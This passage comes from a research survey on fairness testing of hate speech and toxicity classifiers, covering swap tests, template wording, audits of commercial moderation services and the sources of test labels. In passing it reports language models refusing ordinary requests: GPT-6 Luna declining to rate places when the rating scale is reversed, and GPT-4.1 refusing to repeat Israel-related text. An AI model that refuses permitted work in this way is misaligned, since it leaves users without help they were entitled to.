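*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a similar split in hate speech classifiers trained on swapped examples. Their scores were more equal across groups than the original model's on non-toxic phrases such as "hug {IDENTITY}", but less equal on toxic phrases such as "destroy {IDENTITY}" for every identity category except age. Asymmetry can't easily explain the less equal scores, since a call to destroy a group is toxic whichever group it names.

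### Other definitions of fairness

Counterfactual token fairness and causal counterfactual fairness have similar names but measure different things. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) defines the causal version, which requires a prediction to have the same probability for a person and for a hypothetical version of that person with a different protected attribute, once the person's other attributes have been recalculated to reflect the effects of that change.

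Suppose a program scores job applications. A swap test changes "she" to "he" and leaves the rest of the text alone. The causal test uses the application as it would have been if the applicant had been a man, which might mean no career break after the birth of a child. A program that ignores pronouns but penalizes career breaks passes the swap test and may fail the causal test. The causal test requires a model of how gender affects everything else in the application. Garg and colleagues avoid needing such a model by changing only the words in a text, not anyone's identity.

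A third standard, equal error rates, requires a model to make mistakes equally often on real texts about each group. Blindness passes the swap test perfectly for the training terms, but it widened the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments caught, from 0.082 to 0.114.

A model can also fail a swap test while making no errors for either group. Suppose the only toxic comments in a dataset are "I hate A" and "B are gross", for two groups A and B. A model that flags exactly these two comments makes no errors on the dataset. But if it doesn't flag "I hate B" or "A are gross", swapping the groups in either toxic comment changes its answer.

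Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) measured both standards on the same models in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. They call the swap measure "causal", although it changes only words. In one experiment, a simple model predicted people's occupations from the words in their biographies. When they set the weights of all gendered words to zero, the swap gap was exactly zero for every occupation. The model's accuracy still differed between women and men in most occupations, because other words in a biography correlate with gender.

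They also trained BERT to detect toxic comments. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it flagged harmless comments about women than about men. Negative numbers mean it flagged harmless comments about men more often.

| Training method | Real comments | Same comments, gender swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.28 | +0.73 |
| Swapped copies added | −1.52 | +0.24 |
| Training data balanced by removing examples | −0.37 | +1.34 |
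| Both | −0.57 | +0.11 |

The normal model disadvantages a different gender under each of the two standards. Each remedy alone improved the measure it targets and worsened the other, while combining them improved both. The gaps are small and varied by up to about 0.3 points between training runs, but the pattern is clear enough to show that a swap test can't replace measuring error rates on real comments.

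### Does the template's wording decide the result?

Another objection concerns the wording around the identity term. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded published templates by hand, keeping the meaning roughly the same. For example, "The situation makes {PERSON} feel {EMOTION}" became "{PERSON} is feeling {EMOTION} due to the situation". They then repeated the original bias tests with RoBERTa models.

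For sentiment, 13 of 40 new versions of seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine cases a significant difference in favor of men disappeared, in one it reversed, and in three a difference appeared where the original had none. For toxicity, Dixon and colleagues' sum of differences in false positive rates fell by 25%, while the corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences rose by 127%.

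Rewording the template changed the results most in a test of which words a masked language model associates with men. With the template "{PERSON} is {TRAIT}", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. That share rose to 67% when "was" replaced "is", and fell to 6% when "can be described as" did.

These results are a strong reason not to draw conclusions from one template, and the masked-word test used only one. They are a weaker objection to larger sets of templates. Of the 40 reworded sentiment templates, 28 still showed a difference in favor of men and only one showed the opposite. Rewording changed the size of the bias and could change the result for any one template, but the general direction stayed the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend more varied templates, or hand-written fairness datasets where suitable ones exist.

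Rewording a published test can also show whether a developer has tuned a model to do well on it, because the model's bias would then reappear with the new wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tried four alternative wordings on two commercial models that rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents, and found no sign of such tuning in either model. The biggest change was in how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one setting, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the researchers reversed the rating scale.

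A more fundamental reply is to measure how much any harmless edit changes the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers, 14.1%. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender, though it does show that the model is unstable, which is a defect in a medical tool.

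One proposal is to compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words, because larger edits cause more changes in the model's output. In a reanalysis of a published study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons exceeded this baseline, and none of the five involved gender. The baseline may be too strict, since a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, and the medical datasets were small. A null result therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores gender.

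The method can still detect bias. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies of professors and nurses from male to female, the language model Qwen3-32B shifted away from "professor". The shift would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%. But the model usually gave one occupation such a high probability that the swap changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

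### Identical templates in 2026

Wang and Song's HateCheck study, which found that two of four recent models miss more hate against women, avoids some of these problems by comparing groups within each template. For each hateful template, they take the model's error for one group (1 if it misses the sentence, 0 if not) and subtract its average error for the other six. A template therefore scores 1 for women if the model misses only the sentence about women, and 0 if it misses all seven versions. A group's excess error is its average score over all templates.

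GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the excess was only 3.6 percentage points on identical templates. Much of the raw difference came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

The excess for women remained when the prompt included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. It fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, changes small enough to be chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Several of Hy4's explanations included the remark that immigrants were not on the list.

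Some of the gap for women may reflect asymmetric counterfactuals. "I have so much disdain for these women" could be about particular people who happen to be women, whereas a speaker who says "these trans people" has deliberately mentioned the group. HateCheck labels both as hateful, but a careful reader might not. This asymmetry doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about the other groups.

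## What can outsiders learn by testing a commercial moderation service?

A moderation service scores text for other companies' websites. The site sends it a comment, the service returns numbers between 0 and 1 for categories such as "insult", "threat" or "hate", and the site decides what to do with the comment. Outsiders can audit the service by sending it texts with known labels and comparing its scores with the labels, much as Ribeiro and colleagues did with sentiment services and Röttger and colleagues with Perspective.

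### What an auditor can see

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit so far. It covers services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It also records what each provider discloses. Only Google and OpenAI gave a date for the model behind the service. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not explain what definition of hate speech their models use. Jigsaw disclosed the most, including where its training data came from, but not the full data.

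Auditors can measure a difference in scores without being able to explain it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. The cause could be the training texts, the people who labeled them or the instructions those people received.

The provider can also examine the training data. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw re-examined its data after users discovered that Perspective wrongly flagged comments containing identity terms, and found the kind of imbalance that Dixon and colleagues describe.

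### Five services on four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets:

- Civil Comments has fairly long comments written by people, 48 words on average.
- HateXplain has short posts written by people.
- SBIC has real posts, many of them with implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs.
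- ToxiGen has mostly implicit hate in sentences that a language model generated.

They measured over-moderation as the share of harmless texts that a service flags, and under-moderation as the share of hateful texts that it misses. Each cell below gives the two rates in percent, in that order.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
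| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a misprint. The accuracy published for the same test, 70.3%, fits a miss rate of about 54%.

Perspective missed about a fifth of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but three-quarters of those in ToxiGen. It also missed 55% of the hate in SBIC's real posts, so ToxiGen's use of artificial text can't fully explain its higher miss rate. Implicit hate was difficult for every service.

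Perspective's good result on Civil Comments should be read with some caution because Jigsaw published that dataset. Jigsaw reports that its models score between 0.97 and 0.99 on AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, which supports Jigsaw's figure, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Amazon also reached 0.97 on Civil Comments, but it may have trained on this public dataset too, which outsiders cannot check.

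### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups by calculating each group's AUC on a set of texts, half about that group and half sampled at random from the whole dataset. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and guessing would score 50%.

| Group and dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Civil Comments | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
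| Women, ToxiGen | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish people, Civil Comments | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Jewish people, ToxiGen | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| LGBTQIA+ people, Civil Comments | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| LGBTQIA+ people, ToxiGen | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |

On the natural comments, all five services did worse for LGBTQIA+ people than for women. The best service depended on the type of text. For LGBTQIA+ people, Perspective scored 14 points higher than OpenAI on natural comments but 13 points lower on generated sentences. The generated sets are small, with 202 sentences about women and 480 about LGBTQIA+ people.

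Google's moderation service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the service over-moderates severely and urge Google to recalibrate it.

Part of the problem may be how the audit combined Google's scores. For each service, Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories that best matched a dataset. Google's 16 categories include topics such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". If the audit counted these, a neutral sentence about Judaism would have been marked as hate speech just because Google recognized its topic. The words that contributed most to Google's false flags included "hindu", "mormon", "weapon" and "tax", which fits this explanation. Hartmann and colleagues tried several configurations, but Google's figures are still the least certain in the audit.

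### Swapping terms in templates and real posts

Some of these differences may arise because texts about one group are harder to judge, so the second experiment was a swap test. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalized groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and compared the scores. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

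For example, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, higher than "Being Christian is fun" at 0.36. But "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, lower than "Being White is fun" at 0.33.

All five services gave higher hate scores to terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to the counterpart terms, in both templates and real posts. The average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+" label. Amazon had the largest gaps for Muslims and Jews, but these gaps disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI had the smallest gaps overall.

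Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than their counterparts. This may partly be because the list pairs "latino" with "white man", which adds a second identity term.

The templates are short and avoid stereotypes, so a difference in score is easy to attribute to the swapped term. The real posts are harder to interpret. About 85% of them were hateful, and among posts about Muslims the share was 97%, which left only about 120 harmless sentences. Some swaps also changed the meaning. One post mocks someone for being transsexual, and the edited version tells a straight person to get over being straight. Only 31 of the real posts and none of the templates mention disability, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how the service scores text about disabled people. The result for LGBTQIA+ people is the most convincing because it appears in both the templates and the real posts.

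### Which words cause the errors?

The third experiment used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and estimates how much each word contributes to the score. Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP only to texts that a service had misclassified, but the experiment still took more than a million queries.

Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" pushed harmless texts toward the label "hate", while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed hateful texts away from it. This supports the conclusion that the services rely too much on identity terms. But an analysis of errors alone can't show how often the same words lead to correct labels.

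Two of the researchers also read 2,014 of the errors. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed texts, depending on the service. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false flags but only 6% of Perspective's. The two researchers disagreed with some of the dataset's labels. They judged 2% to 13% of the false flags to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the missed texts to be harmless, so the error rates in the first experiment are probably somewhat too high.

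### Seven systems and the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) examines how far different systems agree. It compares Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

A program generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. Fasching and Lelkes added nearly 380,000 positive and neutral sentences as controls. Each system received the same phrases for every group.

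On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", they ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's service to 0.94. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

These gaps somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in every system. Perspective measures toxicity, which includes rudeness, whereas the language models rated hate speech. Two systems could rank all the sentences identically and still have very different averages.

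The services' flagging decisions are easier to compare. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the outputs that OpenAI's service flags a text when its score reaches about 0.40, and Mistral's when it reaches 0.629. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a text with a score of 0.5, but Mistral's would not.

The systems disagree most clearly on the positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. No sensible choice of thresholds would make these two agree. For sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. The systems seem to follow different rules about whether a slur or the name of an extremist group is enough to flag a sentence, and the study can't show which rule is right.

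Generated sentences of this kind also leave out most of the ordinary text on which systems might agree. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) scored real tweets with both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service and found a correlation of 0.72 between their scores, which is substantial agreement but far from enough to make the scores interchangeable.

### Choosing a threshold

When a service returns only scores, users must decide how high a score must be for a comment to count as toxic. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested Perspective on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The first two rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments flagged). The last two columns apply these rates to an imaginary site with 10,000 comments, 200 of them toxic. That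 2% is about the share of comments that moderators removed from Reddit communities in the same study.

| Threshold | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments caught on the site | Harmless comments flagged on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 29% | 122 | about 2,800 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 9% | 54 | about 840 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.4% | 10 | about 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 almost eliminates the false flags, but Perspective then misses nearly all the toxic comments. At 0.5, only about one flag in 24 on the imaginary site would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in the balanced sample because half of its comments are toxic. The datasets in Hartmann and colleagues' audit are also roughly balanced.

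The threshold also explains some of the errors in that audit. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, though, so it usually scored hateful sentences above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

Providers differ in how much they help with this choice. Jigsaw offers guidance on thresholds and discourages sites from removing comments without human review. It also warns that a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7, because the score is a probability, not a measure of severity. Google's documentation includes the warning "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

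### Retraining without notice

Providers retrain their models to cover new slurs and correct known mistakes, so an audit can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

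The change also affected research that used Perspective to measure toxicity. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had used Perspective to score their outputs. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, only about six months after HELM began, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd of 37 in the toxicity ranking.

Jigsaw announces some changes through a mailing group, but says that scores may also change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the date of scoring and to rescore old texts before comparing results. They also recommend that people who maintain regularly updated comparisons keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A behavioral test suite would work well as the control set, because its inputs and expected answers stay fixed.

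Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments twice within a few months and got consistent results. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that every two weeks sends Wikipedia text on 421 topics to OpenAI's moderation service and to chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. In August 2025 the system detected a substantial rise, unannounced by OpenAI, in GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat text related to Israel. Repeated tests can detect such a change and roughly date it, but they can't establish why it happened.

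### The closure of Perspective

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and a change in its mission in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers users no direct help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* surveys 241 papers that used or studied the service. Eighteen are general critiques, and the other 223 divide as follows:

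| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to evaluate or compare with others | 83 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter text for training language models | 29 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective to measure or filter other text, so its errors carried over into their results. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements on the original service.

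Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the evidence. Researchers can use them to check old results and to compare new systems with Perspective on the same texts. But behavioral testing often requires new inputs. To test whether one word caused an odd score, a researcher needs a score for the same sentence with that word changed, and the archive won't have one unless the changed sentence was already in a dataset. The team has therefore asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

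Moving to another closed service could create the same problem. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change under the same name. For new projects, *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends clearly versioned models whose weights researchers can download, keep and run themselves.

The paper also credits Jigsaw for publishing documentation, training data and evidence of its own model's bias. Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published this material, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than its competitors.

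### From the service to the platform

An audit of a moderation service shows how it scores the test texts, but what happens to a post depends on the platform using the service. For example, the Coral Project's plugin for website comments rejects a comment if Perspective's score exceeds 0.8, a default that each site can change. HateCheck's results for Perspective therefore don't show what any particular site deleted.

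Outsiders often don't know which service a platform uses. In an article from the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching says that Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose their models, though he considers it "highly likely" that they use or are seriously considering systems like the seven in the study.

Auditors have to test a platform itself to learn what it does. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which filters live chat on the video platform Twitch. They created streams that no other users could see. One automated account posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices about blocked messages.

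At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages. It blocked all of them once the researchers added slurs, but it also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. Hartmann and colleagues found similar errors in the commercial services.

Even this audit covers only part of Twitch's moderation. Streamers choose their own filter settings, can add banned words and may have human moderators. Some test messages, most of which contained slurs, neither appeared in the chat nor produced a notice. Shukla and colleagues suspect that an undocumented filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. Twitch also repeatedly banned the automated accounts, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the tests.

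Platform records could fill some of these gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that these access rights do not cover separate moderation services such as Perspective.

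## Who decides what the right answer is?

Every failure rate depends on expected answers that somebody supplied. In published test suites, these answers come mainly from the tester's intuition, linguistic rules, agreement among annotators, a platform's written policy, or the community the text is about. Any of these sources can be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that CheckList is not designed to find labeling errors or annotators' biases. If a model's answer differs from the expected one, the test alone can't show which is wrong.

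### Intuition and linguistic rules

Most invariance tests rely on the tester's intuition. CheckList's location test, for example, assumes that swapping place names leaves a tweet's sentiment unchanged. But it is easy to invent tweets for which the assumption fails:

| Original | After the swap | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Fourteen hours to get from Boston to New York." | "Fourteen hours to get from Boston to Tokyo." | A complaint becomes an ordinary travel time |
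| "I flew to Chicago and my bag flew to Dallas." | "I flew to Chicago and my bag flew to Chicago." | The lost bag arrives |
| "This airport is the Venice of the Midwest." | "This airport is the Chernobyl of the Midwest." | Praise becomes an insult |

A model that changes its answer on these pairs is correct, but the test counts the change as a failure. Such pairs probably explain little of the gap between Google's 20.8% failure rate and RoBERTa's 6.4%, because both models received the same kind of edits. But they could account for a meaningful share of a rate as low as 6.4%, so a tester should read some of the failed pairs before treating the failures as defects.

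Linguistic rules leave less room for opinion, but testers can misapply them. Luz de Araujo and Roth corrected the labels of a CheckList test called "Order does matter for asymmetric relations", which had counted "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates even though the order changes the meaning.

Templates magnify a labeling mistake because one label applies to every sentence they generate. With two possible answers, a reversed label turns a pass rate of *p* into 1 − *p*, so a perfect model scores zero. The error is hard to notice in the average over the whole suite because this test is one of 53 and can change the average pass rate by at most 1.9 percentage points.

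A rule can also be too simple. The same suite labels "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" as duplicates, on the assumption that "not negative" means "positive". BERT failed 81.6% of these cases and RoBERTa 88.6%. But a person who is not negative may be neutral. CheckList's sentiment suite allows for this by accepting "neutral" as well as "positive" for "The food is not poor." By that standard, "not duplicates" is a reasonable answer for the question pair, and the high failure rates are weak evidence of a defect.

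### Agreement among annotators

One way to check a tester's labels is to ask other people. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues trained ten annotators and had five of them label each of the original 3,901 cases. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P is the average share of annotator pairs who agree on a case, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often annotators use each label. Kappa is 1 when all annotators agree on every case and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. HateCheck's kappa was 0.93. About 68% of the cases were hateful, so P<sub>e</sub> was roughly 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.56, and about 97% of pairs agreed.

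For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the researchers' label. Röttger and colleagues removed these cases and all others from the same templates, 173 in total. Removing only the 22 would have left some target groups with fewer cases than others.

A high kappa shows that annotators applied a standard consistently, but not that the standard is right. These annotators had all worked on hate speech data before and received individual feedback on 100 practice cases. Eight of the ten had been targets of online abuse. Seven were white, six were British and none was over 39. A different group, trained on a different definition, might agree just as closely on different labels.

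Selecting cases that people agree on also limits what the suite can test. HateCheck contains no jokes because whether a joke is hateful is, in one interviewee's words, "a value judgment thing". A detector that flags every joke about a protected group could therefore get the same HateCheck score as one that allows them all. Human moderators still have to decide what to do with such jokes, and posts that people disagree about are often the hardest to moderate. A suite built on consensus leaves out many of these posts, so even a perfect score doesn't show how a detector handles them.

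### A platform's written policy

A platform can settle some disputed cases by writing rules, which testers can then use as their standard. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines from November 2022. Facebook grouped them into four tiers, with the most severe kinds of hate in Tier 1.

Twenty-eight computer science students worked on the labels. Some searched existing datasets for hateful texts that matched each guideline. They found only three for the rule against offering services to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, so they wrote some examples themselves and generated others with GPT-3. Other students checked the matches, and one objection was enough to remove a text. The team also collected harmless texts that closely resembled the hateful ones. The finished suite has 4,796 hateful and 2,908 harmless examples.

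Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, along with two public RoBERTa models, one from Facebook and one from Cardiff University. Each cell shows the percentage of hateful texts the system missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts it flagged.

| Tier and example | Facebook RoBERTa | Cardiff RoBERTa | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Dehumanization, violence | 40 / 52 | 38 / 39 | 35 / 65 | 22 / 31 |
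| 2: Contempt | 34 / 69 | 37 / 40 | 34 / 74 | 30 / 24 |
| 3: Exclusion from jobs | 63 / 39 | 57 / 33 | 66 / 54 | 50 / 27 |
| 4: Services to change sexual orientation | 61 / 40 | 53 / 36 | 49 / 50 | 46 / 17 |

All four systems missed more hate in the two lower tiers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the systems prioritize severe hate. Another likely reason is that Perspective and OpenAI did not build their services to enforce Facebook's rules. A failure here means that a system does not match those rules, which is a defect only for a site that wants to apply them. The results also do not show how Facebook itself moderates, because the Facebook model tested is a public research model. The error rates for harmless texts are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts, because the team chose difficult examples.

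A written policy can also produce labels that many readers would reject. One guideline prohibits admitting to intolerance of a protected group, so HateModerate labels as hateful a sentence whose author admits to being racist after growing up in "white American systems". Perspective did not flag it, which counts as a failure even though the sentence could well be self-criticism.

People still have to interpret the rules. Several students asked Google, ChatGPT or teammates what a guideline meant. When they checked whether hateful texts matched a guideline, they agreed 89.6% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.521. Most of the texts matched, so annotators would often have agreed by chance.

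The suite's hateful and harmless labels also depend partly on standards other than Facebook's. About two-thirds of the examples come from DynaHate, an older dataset whose annotators applied their own definition of hate speech. A text they considered harmless could still break one of Facebook's rules. The team looked for mislabeled texts and removed about 3.6% of the harmless candidates. If Facebook changes a rule, someone has to revise the labels that depend on it.

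### The affected community

A general policy can misjudge language that members of a group use among themselves, such as reclaimed slurs. Members of the group seem to be the obvious people to ask about it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators labeled the posts containing slurs used against their own communities. Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through networks for people in AI and do not claim that they represent these communities.

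The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.33 on every question, including whether a slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post. Even when Chance and colleagues combined two types of reclaimed use into one label, all annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of the posts.

Annotators disagreed partly because their background knowledge differed. One post used the b-word for people who want "a lemonade moment". One annotator thought the phrase referred to Beyoncé, while another saw no meaning in it, and they labeled the context differently. In interviews, annotators also described personal histories that affected how they judged the words.

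For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues invented sentences with reclaimed slurs and asked members of the groups concerned, whom they knew, whether the sentences were valid and realistic. The group members approved every sentence. Real posts are much less clear. If Chance and colleagues had kept only the posts on which everyone agreed, fewer than 40 of the 300 would have remained.

*Policy Over Purpose* tested eight language model systems against the annotators' majority answers, with Perspective for comparison. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels and, like Fleiss' kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas were between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

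The next table compares the systems on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses reclaimed uses or wrongly labels other uses as reclaimed. The last column shows the effect of adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use or, for ShieldGemma, a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy.

| System | Type | F1 for reclaimed use | Effect of the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
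| GPT-4o | General | Highest of the general models | Better |
| Gemma 2 | General | Among the lowest without definitions | Better |
| Llama 3 | General | 0.01 below LlamaGuard 3 | Worse |
| WildChat | General | Above WildGuard | Worse |
| Omni-Moderation | Moderation | Slightly below GPT-4o | Better |
| ShieldGemma | Moderation | 0.45 | Rose to 0.64 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Moderation | 0.01 above Llama 3 | Not adjustable |
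| WildGuard | Moderation | 0.00 | Not adjustable |

ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became less likely to flag anything. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that definitions cannot supply the contextual judgment the task needs.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of definitions, however. For most of the adjustable systems, the new prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community. The annotators had made this assumption when deciding whether a use was reclaimed, but it was missing from the original prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question the annotators had answered.

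The labels also make the low kappas hard to interpret. Annotators' agreement on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed was slightly below chance (alpha = −0.025). A majority vote is therefore an unreliable standard, so a system's near-zero kappa is weak evidence of a defect. The audit also treated every use that was not reclaimed as derogatory, but one of the 300 posts uses the anti-gay slur as British slang for a cigarette, and neither label fits it.

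WildGuard's result is more convincing because it flagged every reclaimed example, whatever the context. The audit did not include the leading models of 2026.

### One standard or many?

Some researchers respond to disagreement by fixing one standard in advance, while others record each annotator's view. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive, and compared them by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators.

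| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give a personal view of whether the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition did not. The definitions in *Policy Over Purpose* were also short, so its results don't show whether detailed guidelines would help language models more.

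The main argument for a fixed standard is consistency. A platform needs its moderators and detectors to make the same decision about the same post. Under a fixed standard, disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and either can be corrected. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the standard and object to it. But whoever chooses the standard may ignore the views of marginalized people who had no part in the choice.

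Recording disagreement preserves minority views that a majority vote would discard, and these may be the views of the people a post targets. The individual answers also show which posts are contested, and developers can use them to estimate how many users would accept a decision. But a representative picture requires many annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness without a fixed standard.

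Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they urge researchers to choose one deliberately. An ordinary pass rate requires the prescriptive approach, because each test case needs an expected answer. A tester could instead score each answer by the share of annotators who agree with it. If three of five annotators consider a post hateful, flagging it scores 0.6 and not flagging it scores 0.4. Neither answer can score 1, so the tester would also need to report the highest possible score.

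A fixed standard seems the better basis for a pass rate when a platform has to enforce a rule. Recorded disagreement still helps identify posts that need human review or a clearer rule.

### The same answers under two labelings

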